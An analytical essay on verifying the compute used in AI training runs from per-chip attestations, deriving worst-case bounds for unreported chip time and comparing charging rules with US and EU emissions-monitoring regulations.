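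In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the device that monitors each chip creates a new session ID and resets its operation counter to zero after every power cycle. A verifier therefore has to add up the operation counts from all of a chip's sessions, since using only the latest one would miss the operations from before the last power cycle.

When a technician replaces a failed board, the new one has a new identity, and the register must list both. The new chip's timeline starts when the developer takes delivery. The old chip's continues until someone proves its removal, because until then the verifier can't rule out that the "dead" chip is working in another room. If a chip disappears for good, its timeline continues until the run ends, so a chip that fails on day 10 of a 60-day run adds 50 days of gap. The developer can establish that the run has ended by giving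 the verifier a hash of the final weights. If a custodian collected dead boards every week, no failure would add more than seven days of gap.

Chips that come back after a long silence also warrant some suspicion, because opening up a device takes it offline for a while. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) describes schemes that detect physical attacks by looking for absent devices. The protocol in *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017) shuts out any device that misses a heartbeat, because a device needs each heartbeat to obtain the next. That would be too strict for a training cluster, where chips often drop out. A more sensible policy is to inspect a chip that has been silent for days before accepting any report from it that lowers the count.

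Spares raise the opposite problem, because the developer has to prove that they did no work. Meta keeps a few GPUs on standby to replace failed ones quickly. If a developer held 100 spares for a 5,000-chip run and could not attest that they were idle, counting them would raise the run's chip-time by up to 2%. If the guarantee processor proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* existed, it could verify that a chip was idle or offline, and idle spares would not have to be counted.

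A run can also pause on one cluster and resume on another. The checkpoint's hash again links the two parts, and the operations from the first cluster carry over. The verifier needs both clusters on the register for the whole period, because either could have kept training during the supposed pause. If the second cluster belongs to a different company, a register of one company's chips won't include it. Shavit suggests that an international verifier could handle collusion by monitoring all owners as though they were one.

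### When chips leave by design

Chips may leave a run because something broke or the developer wanted them elsewhere. They also leave as a normal part of elastic training, which *Direct Model State Migration for Elastic Training of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as letting a job continue under varying resources.

The largest documented case is Meta's test of a fault-tolerant training scheme on about 98,000 H100s in four data-centre buildings, described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Meta divided the chips into 12 replicas of 8,192, each with a full copy of the model and its own share of the training data. After each step, which took about 20 seconds, the replicas exchanged gradients (the weight adjustments each had calculated) and added them up.

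When one GPU fails, its whole replica goes offline, finds a replacement and reboots, while the other 11 replicas carry on training after a short stall. The returning replica copies the current weights from a healthy one. The others are still training during that step, so the returning replica contributes a gradient of zero and ends the step with the same weights as the others.

One broken chip therefore changes 8,192 timelines, although the job as a whole never restarts and may keep the same number. A verifier that looked only for new jobs would miss the change. The returning chips also belong to the run for a step in which they train on nothing, so membership in the run doesn't reliably show that a chip was working. The verifier still counts that step and the time spent rebooting, because it has no proof that the chips were idle.

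A departing replica is more worrying than a departing chip because it has a full copy of the model, 8,192 chips and everything else it needs to continue training alone. A developer could announce a failure, train a second version of the model on it for a week and report a slow repair. The rule for gaps covers this if the verifier applies it to all 8,192 chips, not only to the one that failed.

This way of training will probably become more common. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of fault-tolerant exchange in the communication software that Meta developed for Llama 4. Salpekar and colleagues quote Google's statement that training for Gemini continues on fewer chips after a local failure.

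Elastic training could make part of the verifier's job easier. Meta's replicas already share their health status at every step. Over 60 days of 20-second steps, 12 replicas would produce about 3.1 million status entries, each covering thousands of chips. These entries come from the developer's software, so they would count as evidence only if the chips attested to that software and signed the list of member replicas.

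### Tying a chip's time to one run

A signed job identifier is the simplest way to link a chip to a run, but it is only as reliable as the software that supplies it. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype that documents training jobs, signs hashes of each job's input and output files. It uses a single platform key, so its signatures identify the platform but not the chips that did the work.

Shavit proposes a stronger link based on the model's weights. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece of it. At random times, the chip's firmware copies that piece to storage and records its hash, which the chip can sign. The developer must later produce a training history that leads to those exact weights, and the verifier checks it by repeating short segments of the training. A chip that worked on the run would then have pieces of the model on record, even if the developer had given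 the job a false name. However, Shavit leaves open how to make these histories reliably hard to fake.

Measurements from outside the chip can cast doubt on a label but can't supply the correct one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a GPU draws matches its declared work. In an experiment with one small model on one GPU, hidden training, honest training and non-AI work all received similar scores, so an alarm meant only that the work differed from the declaration. Such an alarm is enough to change "attested in other work" back to a gap, but it doesn't show which run the chip was working on.

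If a chip's time is not tied to a particular run, the verifier counts it toward the run being examined. If the verifier is examining three runs by the same developer, it counts the same hours toward each, because the chip could have served any of them. Each of the three bounds is still valid on its own, but the verifier must not add them together, because the total may exceed the compute the chips could physically perform.

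The same applies to a chip shared between two runs, because its utilisation figure doesn't show how much of the work belonged to each. Unless the chip signs a record of each switch between jobs, all of its time has to be counted toward both runs.

### Is a record of every chip too large?

Erben and colleagues object that with 100,000 GPUs, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so submitting a log for each failure becomes unwieldy. They suggest that regulators instead accept average GPU participation, average utilisation and total running time.

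Suppose 100,000 chips each send a one-kilobyte report every ten minutes for 60 days. The resulting 864 million reports would take up 864 gigabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, and the verifier would have to check about 167 signatures a second. The labelled timelines would be much smaller. Even if each of the 2,880 failures started a new stretch on every chip's timeline, the 288 million stretches would take up about 18 gigabytes at 64 bytes each.

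Developers already handle data like this. Salpekar and colleagues describe a diagnostic tool at Meta that collects tracing data from every GPU in a job every 5 to 20 seconds and analyses jobs of 32,000 or more GPUs in under five seconds. The objection would be fair against a log of everything the chips compute, which *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates would grow by a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips. That comes to about 5.2 million gigabytes over 60 days.

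Confidentiality is a better argument for aggregates, since timelines for every chip would reveal how a developer builds its clusters and how often they fail. But the developer doesn't have to hand over the whole record. It could give the verifier a hash of the record at regular intervals and later reveal the entries for chips an inspector picks at random. Guarantee processors could also combine the receipts proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* into a single statement that a result took fewer than a stated number of operations. The verifier could trust such a total because the developer wouldn't have calculated it.

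Aggregates from the developer can still give the right total. In the three-phase run, an average of 4,167 chips participated, and multiplying by 60 days gives the correct 250,000 chip-days. But the verifier couldn't tell whether the developer had also counted some of those chips in another run. It also couldn't remove the reports that relied on broken firmware, and it would have no list of chips to choose from for inspection.

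An average also doesn't show how the missing time was distributed. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100s reports average participation of 95% over 60 days. Every chip may have been absent for three days in total, a few minutes at a time, or 5,000 chips may have been absent for the whole period. At 40% utilisation, those 5,000 chips could complete a separate run just over the EU threshold. The bound on the declared run is the same in both cases, but inspectors would need a record of each chip to know which 5,000 to look for.

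## Computing the worst-case bound

Once every moment on every chip's timeline has a label, the verifier can convert the record into operations. The place to start is the European Commission's remedy for a changing number of chips, in paragraph 128 of its guidelines. With the periods of constant number labelled k, it comes to

C = Σₖ Nₖ × Lₖ × H × Uₖ

N and L matter only through their product, chip-time. One of the Commission's worked examples takes 370,000 H100 GPU-hours from the model's documentation and assumes 50% utilisation to get 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The answer would be the same for 370 chips over 1,000 hours or 1,000 chips over 370 hours.

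The sum can therefore run over individual chips, as before, and now also over the intervals on their timelines:

C = Σᵢ Σₖ Hᵢ × dᵢₖ × uᵢₖ

Hᵢ is the peak rate of chip i, dᵢₖ is the length in seconds of the kth interval on its timeline, and uᵢₖ is the chip's utilisation on this run during that interval. An interval is a stretch of time with a single label. The timelines meet the Commission's requirement that the periods match the total duration of training, because every moment on them has exactly one label.

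### Deriving the two bounds

The verifier gets Hᵢ from the register and dᵢₖ from the timeline. For uᵢₖ, it can use only what the evidence proves, which depends on the label.

If the chip was provably idle, removed or busy with other work, uᵢₖ is zero and the interval drops out of the sum. If the chip was in the run and has a meter, the meter gives the number of operations, mᵢₖ, directly, so the verifier doesn't need uᵢₖ. For a gap, the verifier knows only that uᵢₖ is between 0 and 1. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts utilisation in practice anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the implementation.

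Setting uᵢₖ to 0 in every gap gives the lower bound, and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound:

Lower bound = Σ mᵢₖ (metered intervals)

Upper bound = Σ mᵢₖ (metered intervals) + Σ Hᵢ × dᵢₖ (gaps)

The difference between the bounds is the most that the silent chips could have done.

With membership reports alone, attested time in the run counts at the peak rate too:

Upper bound = Σ Hᵢ × dᵢₖ (attested intervals in the run, and gaps)

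The lower bound is then zero, because a chip can belong to a run and do no work. If only some chips have meters, the verifier can use mᵢₖ for their attested intervals and the peak rate for the other chips' intervals.

The lower bound may be too high if a chip left the run between two reports that place it there, because the meter may have counted work for another job. A strict lower bound would include only intervals with proof that the job didn't change. It would still be a bound on hardware operations, and the Commission leaves some of those, such as recomputed activations, out of its total.

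Adding up the chips' own counters avoids double-counting without tracking where each operation came from, because each counter covers only what its chip executed, and every operation happens on exactly one chip. The receipts proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* need fairly detailed tracking, because one intermediate result may go to many chips, and each of them passes on a record of the work behind it.

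Shavit also assumed that training could run at the chips' peak rate when he calculated how many chips an inspector would need to sample. This assumption is conservative because a violator would then need the fewest chips, which makes the run hardest to catch. At the peak rate, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 314 H100s one year. At 40% utilisation it would take 785, and random inspections would be more likely to find one of them.

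Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, use the same product formula to audit how much compute a cloud provider supplies to each customer. The provider adds up the operations in each customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed. If the provider can't measure utilisation directly, they let it use a default value or work from power consumption. That seems fine for an audit that already relies on the provider's records. But a default gives an estimate rather than a worst-case bound, because a customer whose utilisation was above the default would have used more compute than estimated.

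### The procedure

The verifier can keep both bounds as running totals. The simplest method is to count all chip time at the peak rate at first, then subtract time as evidence comes in.

1. List every chip on the register, with its peak rate and the time for which the verifier must account for it.
2. Set the lower total to zero. Set the upper total to the sum, over all chips, of the peak rate times that length of time.
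3. Go through the labelled intervals one by one. For metered work on the run, subtract Hᵢ × dᵢₖ from the upper total and then add mᵢₖ to both totals. For proven idleness, other work or removal, subtract Hᵢ × dᵢₖ from the upper total and add nothing. Leave gaps alone, along with any attested time in the run that has no meter reading.
4. Check that no mᵢₖ is greater than Hᵢ × dᵢₖ. If one is, then the peak rate, the meter or the clock is wrong, and the upper total isn't safe until the verifier finds out which.
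5. When a late report turns part of a gap into an attested interval, apply steps 3 and 4 to that part.
6. When a report turns out to be invalid, undo its entry. For metered work, subtract mᵢₖ from both totals and add Hᵢ × dᵢₖ back to the upper one. For the labels that count as zero, just add Hᵢ × dᵢₖ back.
7. When the run has ended and the deadline for late reports has passed, state both totals together with the assumptions behind them.

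Each interval contributes one term, so the order in which the reports arrive doesn't affect the final totals. The verifier still has to store what it entered for each interval to carry out step 6.

While the run is still going, the time in step 2 keeps growing. A chip with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s adds 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations to the upper total every hour. If the chip then reports that it worked at 40% of its peak for that hour, the upper total falls by 2.16 × 10¹⁸. The upper total therefore climbs between reports and drops whenever one arrives, so a reading taken just before a batch of reports will be higher than one taken just after.

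### Four chips over ten hours

Suppose four chips are on the register for a 10-hour run. Each has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the meters show 40% utilisation whenever a chip reports work on the run. At that utilisation, a chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour, compared with 3.6 × 10¹⁸ at its peak rate.

Chip A reports throughout. Chip B goes silent for two hours, restarts during that time, and comes back with its counter at zero. (If the counter had kept running, B's next reading would have included the work done in those two hours, and there would be no gap.) Chip C fails at hour 6 and never returns, and nobody proves what happened to it. Chip D sits idle for seven hours, which its unchanged meter reading proves, and then joins the run for the last three.

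The run has 27 attested chip-hours: ten from A, eight from B, six from C and three from D. The gaps are the two hours when B sent no attestations and the four hours after C failed. The table shows how the two totals change, in units of 10¹⁹ operations, as the verifier makes each entry.

| Entry | Lower total | Upper total |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 40 chip-hours at the peak rate | 0 | 14.40 |
| A's 10 metered hours | 1.44 | 12.24 |
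| B's 8 metered hours | 2.59 | 10.51 |
| C's 6 metered hours | 3.46 | 9.22 |
| D's 3 metered hours | 3.89 | 8.57 |
| D's 7 idle hours | 3.89 | 6.05 |

So the run used between 3.89 × 10¹⁹ and 6.05 × 10¹⁹ operations. The formula gives the same upper bound directly by adding 3.89 × 10¹⁹ operations for 27 hours of metered work and 2.16 × 10¹⁹ for six hours at the peak rate.

The second-to-last row shows the result if D's first seven hours were unattested. The upper bound would be 8.57 × 10¹⁹, or 42% higher, even though D did nothing in that time. Membership reports would give an upper bound of 1.19 × 10²⁰, because the verifier would count all 33 hours of attested work and gaps at the peak rate.

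Now suppose the verifier receives a meter reading that B signed before it restarted, which B's host computer stored and sent the next day. The reading includes a time marker that the verifier published one hour into the gap. B can't have signed the marker before it existed, so the reading covers at least the first hour of the gap. It is 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations higher than B's previous reading. The verifier subtracts one hour of operations at the peak rate from the upper bound, then adds the metered operations to both bounds. The upper bound falls to 5.83 × 10¹⁹ and the lower bound rises to 4.03 × 10¹⁹.

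A counter accumulates, so a single late reading covers everything since the last one. A late report that only named B's job couldn't have done this. If B signed somewhat later than the marker, the reading also includes some operations from the second hour. The verifier still counts that hour at the peak rate, so it counts those operations twice, which can only make the upper bound too high.

### What has to be true

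The upper bound depends on a complete register, true peak rates, uncopied keys and accurate meters. Suppose B kept working at 40% while it was silent and C was in fact dead. The true total would then be 29 hours of work, or 4.18 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is well below the bound of 6.05 × 10¹⁹.

The bound is guaranteed only if the register is complete. If a fifth chip that isn't on the register works alongside the others for all 10 hours, the true total rises to 5.62 × 10¹⁹. The bound still holds, but only because the gaps left some slack in it. With two such chips, the true total is 7.06 × 10¹⁹, which exceeds the bound.

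Even a list with every serial number on it doesn't guarantee a correct bound. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment that had already left. A replica can't sign anything, but a dead chip can't either, so the missing signature wouldn't reveal the fake. If the developer gave a custodian a fake board with C's serial number on it, the verifier would relabel C's last four hours as removed, and the bound would fall to 4.61 × 10¹⁹. If the real C had kept working at 40%, the true total would be 4.75 × 10¹⁹. Avellar and Grunewald recommend probing equipment to check that it works, but that can't expose a fake board presented as broken, so the custodian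 would have to look inside it.

The bound depends on the verifier using the chips' true peak rates. Suppose the verifier used the 16-bit rate, but the chips can run twice as fast in 8-bit. B and C could then have performed 4.32 × 10¹⁹ operations in their six hours of gaps, so the bound should have been 8.21 × 10¹⁹. Step 4 would reveal the error only if some chip exceeded the assumed rate while its meter was reporting.

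A chip designer who colludes with the developer could also publish a false specification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests comparing a new chip with known ones as a rough check. For a precise check, inspectors could strip a sample chip layer by layer and scan it to work out how many operations it can perform per clock cycle. They could measure the clock speed separately, perhaps from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

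**Uncopied keys.** Anyone who extracts a chip's private key can sign reports in its name. Scher and Thiergart raise this as the main security problem for chips that attest to their location, and it applies equally here. If the developer copies D's key to an ordinary computer, which reports seven hours of idleness while D works on the run at its peak rate, the true total becomes 6.70 × 10¹⁹, which is above the bound. If the verifier finds out, it has to treat all 10 of D's hours as a gap, because it can no longer trust D's meter readings. The upper bound then rises to 9.22 × 10¹⁹ and the lower bound falls to 3.46 × 10¹⁹.

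This assumption may be the hardest to defend, because the developer has the chips in its building. According to Shavit, hardware security researchers generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation. He has more confidence in inspecting chips afterwards, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. Revoking a stolen key stops its further use but doesn't correct the totals that relied on it.

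The bound holds only if the meters are accurate. If they counted each fused multiply-add as one operation instead of two, they would record half of the true number of operations. The metered part of the bound would then be 1.94 × 10¹⁹, and adding the gaps would give 4.10 × 10¹⁹, just under the true total. Assuming full use during the gaps offsets most of the error here. In a run without gaps, the upper bound would be half of what it should be.

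Even with good keys and meters, the bound can be too low if the verifier relies on the developer's labels to decide which compute to count as zero. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the example of a developer who claims that 80% of a data centre's compute serves users and 20% goes to training, when the whole facility is working on a single large training run. A verifier who subtracted the 80% would get a bound equal to a fifth of the compute actually used.

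A verifier who doubts some of these assumptions can do without them, at a price. In the four-chip example:

| Evidence used | Lower bound | Upper bound | Assumptions behind the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register only | 0 | 1.44 × 10²⁰ | Complete register, true peak rates |
| Membership reports | 0 | 1.19 × 10²⁰ | The same, plus uncopied keys |
| Metered reports | 3.89 × 10¹⁹ | 6.05 × 10¹⁹ | The same, plus uncopied keys and honest meters |

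### The same bounds in statistics

The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this form for surveys in which some of the answers are missing. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988), he considers the average of some quantity across a population when researchers observe it for only some of the people. The average splits into two parts:

average = (average among the observed × share observed) + (average among the missing × share missing)

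The survey provides everything needed to calculate the overall average except the average of the missing answers, and a larger sample with the same share missing would not reveal it. But if every answer must lie between K₀ and K₁, so must that average. Setting every missing answer to K₀ gives a lower bound on the overall average, and setting every one to K₁ gives an upper bound. The bounds differ by (K₁ − K₀) × the share missing.

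Manski's example is a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Researchers interviewed 106 men in December 1985 and tried to find them again six months later. They located 64, of whom 21 had a home. The share of the 106 who had a home was therefore between 20% (21 men, if none of the other 42 had found one) and 59% (63 men, if all of them had). These bounds hold regardless of why the 42 men were missing.

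For chips, the population is the 40 registered chip-hours, and the quantity is the share of its peak rate, between 0 and 1, at which a chip worked on the run in a given hour. The verifier observes 27 chip-hours at 0.4 and seven of D's at 0. The other six are missing. Setting them to 0 makes the average over all 40 chip-hours 0.27, and setting them to 1 makes it 0.42. Forty chip-hours at the peak rate come to 1.44 × 10²⁰ operations, so the bounds are 3.89 × 10¹⁹ and 6.05 × 10¹⁹ operations, the same as before.

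The distance between the two averages is 0.15, which is exactly the unattested share g, or six hours out of 40. It doesn't depend on how hard the reporting chips worked. (If the chips had different peak rates, the verifier would have to weight each hour by the chip's peak rate before calculating the share.)

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, calls such a bound sharp, meaning that the evidence doesn't exclude any value inside it. For example, a total of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations in the four-chip run would fit every report if B and C had worked at about 51% of their peak rate during the gaps. Any other total between the bounds would fit with some other percentage. The verifier can therefore narrow the range only by adding evidence or assumptions, not by using more sophisticated arithmetic.

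The worst-case bound requires the missing values to fall within a bounded range. Manski points out in a 1988 paper that the logarithm of a person's wage has no obvious upper limit, so a single missing worker could in principle raise the average by any amount. For chips, the peak rate provides the upper limit. Without a reliable figure for it, the six hours of gaps could contain any number of operations.

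Whether a worst-case bound is narrow enough to be useful depends on how much data is missing. William Cochran, who helped to propose a similar analysis of surveys in 1954, later decided that the resulting values were too large to be useful. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) reports that fewer than 2% of the people contacted for recent US election polls commonly respond. A worst-case bound on a candidate's support would then be at least 98 percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful. The US government's main household survey had a response rate of 67.1% in July 2025, so a similar bound would be about 33 points wide. The four-chip run's records are more complete than either survey's, and its bound has no sampling error because the verifier accounts for every chip on the register.

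The usual alternative is to assume that data are missing at random, so that the missing values resemble the observed ones on average. In Minneapolis this would put the rate at 21 out of 64, or 33%. Manski argues that the assumption is rarely credible unless the data come from something like a well-run randomised experiment. Under his Law of Decreasing Credibility, conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

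The assumption looks even weaker for chips. The men who disappeared from the Minneapolis survey presumably weren't trying to change its result, but a developer who wants a low count can choose which chips stop attesting and when, and has an incentive to choose the ones doing the most computation. Assuming less than the worst case for gaps would require evidence that the developer didn't, or couldn't, make that choice.

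## Choosing what to charge for missing time

The worst-case bound counts each gap in a chip's attestations as time spent working on the run at the chip's peak rate. This full-use charge is the highest possible, and several lower charges look more realistic. Whether any of them is safe depends mostly on who decides when a chip stops attesting.

### Five charges for one gap

A hypothetical metered chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It normally reports every hour but stops for ten hours, and its counter is at zero when it returns, so no later reading covers the gap. Its reports over the whole run average 40% utilisation, and 95% of them are at or below 48%. The last report before the gap shows 10%, because the job had stalled for most of that hour.

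| Charge | Utilisation assumed | Operations counted (10¹⁹) | Most work the charge could miss (10¹⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 3.60 |
| Last reported rate | 10% | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| Run's average | 40% | 1.44 | 2.16 |
| 95th percentile | 48% | 1.73 | 1.87 |
| Full use | 100% | 3.60 | 0 |

Only the full-use charge can't be too low, but it can be too high. If the chip was dead for all ten hours, the right charge is zero, and the full-use charge adds 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations that never happened. If the chip kept training at its usual rate, the average charge is right, and the full-use charge is two and a half times the actual amount.

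The last reported rate depends on a single hour. If that hour's report had shown 55%, the same gap would have counted for more than five times as much. A developer could also slow a chip down for an hour before cutting it off to reduce that amount.

The 95th percentile seems safer because the chip exceeded it in only one reported hour in twenty, but it describes only the hours in which the chip was reporting. If a Rubin chip switched from FP16 to FP4 during the gap, a percentile taken from its FP16 reports would probably miss more than four-fifths of the work.

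### Why silence should never lower the count

The argument for the full-use charge has four premises:

1. The developer wants a low count.
2. The developer can cause gaps and choose when they happen.
3. The developer knows how the verifier will charge for them.
4. The charge is lower than what the chip could have done in the gap.

If all four are true, the developer can lower the count by silencing chips whenever they work faster than the rate the verifier charges.

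The first premise holds for any developer close to a threshold. A developer whose run is a hundredth of the threshold has little reason to care, but a harsh charge also does it little harm. The second premise is hard to deny, because the developer controls the building, the power and the network, and can block the messages without breaking any cryptography. A verifier could try to defeat the third premise by keeping its rule secret, but developers could probably work out the rule from earlier results, and they could hardly challenge a total without knowing how the verifier calculated it.

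The verifier controls the remaining premise, the fourth, and the full-use charge makes it false. A silent hour then adds at least as much to the count as any honest report could have, so the developer can't gain by silence, whatever the chip was doing. This still depends on accurate peak rates and a complete register.

Charging for missing time at full use also gives developers a reason to keep chips reporting, but only if the reports include meter readings and not just membership. At 40% utilisation, an unreported hour counts for two and a half times as much as a reported one.

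The argument is about what a developer could do, and most gaps may well be innocent. If whistleblowers or inspectors were likely to expose deliberate gaps and the penalties were heavy, a lower charge might deter cheating well enough. But the verifier would then have to state that the total is an estimate that relies on deterrence.

### Random gaps and chosen gaps

Filling gaps with an average assumes, as in the Minneapolis survey, that the data are missing at random. For chips, this means that the chance of an hour going unreported does not depend on how much work the chip did in that hour. Even then, the average can be wrong for any one gap, but the errors tend to cancel out over many gaps.

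If a developer controls which hours are missing, the errors in the verifier's count may not cancel out. For example, a chip that works for 100 hours, half at 60% utilisation and half at 20%, has a true total of 40 hours at the peak rate. The table shows the verifier's count, in the same unit, for different sets of missing hours.

| Hours missing | Gaps filled with the average | Gaps charged as full use |
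|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| 10 at random (typical result) | 40 | 46 |
| 10 of the busy hours | 37.8 | 44 |
| All 50 busy hours | 20 | 60 |

Hiding busy hours lowers the count in two ways under the average charge. The verifier replaces each missing hour with a figure below its actual compute, and the average falls because it no longer includes the busiest hours. In the last row, the developer halves the count without falsifying any reports.

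Even when nobody is cheating, gaps may not be random. A crashed chip does no work, so charging the average rate overstates its compute. Chips may also fail more often under heavy load, in which case the average rate could understate their compute just before they stop completely.

The verifier can't tell from the reports it has whether the missing hours resemble the reported ones, because it doesn't have the missing values to compare. Stored readings that arrive late show what happened in some gaps, but the developer decides which ones to send. Using the average of the reported hours for the missing ones would be sound if the verifier chose at random which hours went unreported and the developer learned of the choice only afterwards. Chips with cumulative counters hardly need such a scheme, because their next reading includes the compute done during the gap.

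### Honest developers and broken hardware

The obvious objection to counting missing time at full utilisation is that it penalises honest developers for hardware faults. A dead chip that waits a week for collection would add as much to the count as a working chip at 40% utilisation adds in 17.5 days, so the developer is worse off owning a dead chip than using a healthy one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises a similar problem in compute accounting. The verifier estimates how many chip-hours the declared work needed by assuming it ran very efficiently, so an honest developer with less efficient software will have used more chip-hours than it can explain. The paper suggests assuming the best utilisation achievable in practice instead of a large overestimate, and helping developers to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

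The usual reply is that developers can improve their reporting. They can install a second network link, store signed readings until a connection returns, and have dead boards collected every day instead of every week. An outside sensor, such as the current probe in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, could also keep recording when a chip's own reports stop. Similarly, US power plants must monitor their emissions continuously, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), they don't have to fill in missing data for hours when a suitable backup monitor was running. The backup must be certified before the gap begins, so a plant can't pick a convenient instrument afterwards.

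Whether a developer can avoid being charged for missing time depends on the fault. If a cable breaks outside the data centre, stored readings can fill the gap once the link returns. The same is true if the verifier's own servers fail, provided the chips have cumulative meters. Without those meters, the developer can't prevent a gap caused by the verifier's failure by spending more, so the verifier should pay for backups.

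A power cut is harder to handle because restarting may reset the counters. If all 5,000 chips in the first phase of the earlier example run lost power for 12 hours, the charge would be 2,500 chip-days at the peak rate, about 2.5% of the run's true total. The developer could avoid this charge with meters that save their last reading, or with independent proof that the chips had no power, but it would have to pay for either one before the cut.

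The reply fails if researchers find a flaw in the manufacturer's firmware that makes every past report unreliable. All 250,000 chip-days of the example run would become gaps, and at the H100's FP8 rate the bound would rise from 8.5 × 10²⁴ to at least 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could have done little about it except buy chips from several manufacturers.

Even so, the charge should stay as it is, because someone who knew about the flaw early could have used it to hide work, and the bound has to allow for that. It seems better to soften the consequences of the charge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several responses to ambiguous findings, starting with asking for clarification and investigating the suspicious area more closely. Enforcers could also impose part of a penalty, or impose it with some probability, to deter a developer from building one large violation out of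 many ambiguous ones.

### A cap on charged gaps

The verifier could also spare honest developers by limiting how many gaps it charges for. A 60-day run on 5,000 chips that fails every three hours has 480 failures. If each failure stops one chip from attesting for an hour, and the verifier charges only for the 100 longest gaps, the developer saves 380 chip-hours out of 7.2 million, which is hardly worthwhile.

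The cap is far more useful to a dishonest developer, because the verifier charges nothing for silence beyond it. If the developer silenced 1,000 chips for 30 days, the verifier would charge for 100 of them and ignore the other 900, or 27,000 chip-days. At full utilisation, those 900 chips could do as much work in that time as they normally do in 67,500 chip-days at 40% utilisation, which is more than a fifth of the run's normal work.

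Limiting the gaps a developer may have works better than limiting the gaps the verifier charges for. Suppose a treaty treats unreported time above 1% of a run's chip-time as a breach, which allows 3,000 chip-days of gaps in the same run. If the verifier charges nothing for these gaps, it still knows that they hide at most 3,000 chip-days of work at the peak rate. But its total is an upper bound only if it adds those 3,000 chip-days back, and a developer with few gaps would then be charged more than under the ordinary full-use charge.

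### How emissions rules fill missing hours

Power plant regulators have dealt with missing reports for decades. In the United States, most fossil-fuel plants must continuously measure the carbon dioxide, nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide they emit. When a monitor fails, the plant fills the missing hours with substitute values. These become harsher as the monitor's availability (the share of operating time for which it has valid data) falls. The US federal regulation *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, published online in the eCFR, sets out the scale for sulphur dioxide. The last column applies it to the ten-hour chip gap, also assuming that the chip came back at 40% utilisation and never reported more than 55%.

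| Monitor availability | Short gap | Longer gap | Charge for the chip gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | The higher of that average and the 90th percentile | 25% |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | The higher of that average and the 95th percentile | 48% |
| 80% to 90% | Highest recent value | Highest recent value | 55% |
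| Below 80% | Maximum potential value | Maximum potential value | 100% |

The percentiles and the highest value come from the last 720 hours of valid data. For nitrogen oxides and gas flow, a plant must also use the maximum potential value if it has no earlier data for comparable or higher output. The same rule would assign the maximum potential value to a new chip with no record.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2021) makes a similar argument. The data determine whether plants comply with cap-and-trade programmes, so plants don't want to overreport, and harsher substitute values encourage them to keep their monitors working. Between 2015 and 2019, only 0.6% of operating hours had missing or invalid data. About 42% of those hours fell in the agency's category with the highest likelihood of overestimation. The low total is consistent with the incentive working, but doesn't prove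 it without a comparison to similar plants under a milder rule.

The agency's greenhouse gas reporting rules are less strict. Under the eCFR, plants replace missing fuel properties, such as carbon content, with the average of the values before and after the gap. These rules require reporting but don't cap emissions, so a plant has less to gain from missing data.

The sliding scale would be risky for chips. A chip could go silent for three 24-hour periods in 60 days and still have 95% availability. If it sat idle for an hour before and after each period, the charge would be zero. With 5,000 chips, this could hide 15,000 chip-days at the peak rate, equal to 37,500 chip-days at 40% utilisation. This trick would be harder at a power plant. According to another section of the eCFR, a plant has to fill in missing data whenever it burns any fuel. To apply that rule, someone has to be able to tell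 whether the plant was running even when its emissions monitor was not. The verifier can't tell whether a silent chip was running. Emissions also tend to follow the plant's fuel use and output, whereas a chip can go from idle to full speed almost immediately.

Overreporting also has different consequences. In a cap-and-trade programme, each extra tonne reported uses up allowances, so every plant has a reason to report accurately. An AI compute threshold doesn't affect a developer until the bound on its training run's compute gets close to the threshold.

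The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets monitoring rules for the EU's emissions trading system. In the version in force at the end of 2020, a plant replaces a missing concentration reading with the average plus twice the standard deviation. If the example chip's reports had a standard deviation of five percentage points, this would give a charge of 50%, or 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. For other measurements, such as gas flow, the plant calculates the output from the materials or energy that went in. If a monitor is out of action for more than five consecutive days, the operator must tell the authorities and propose improvements.

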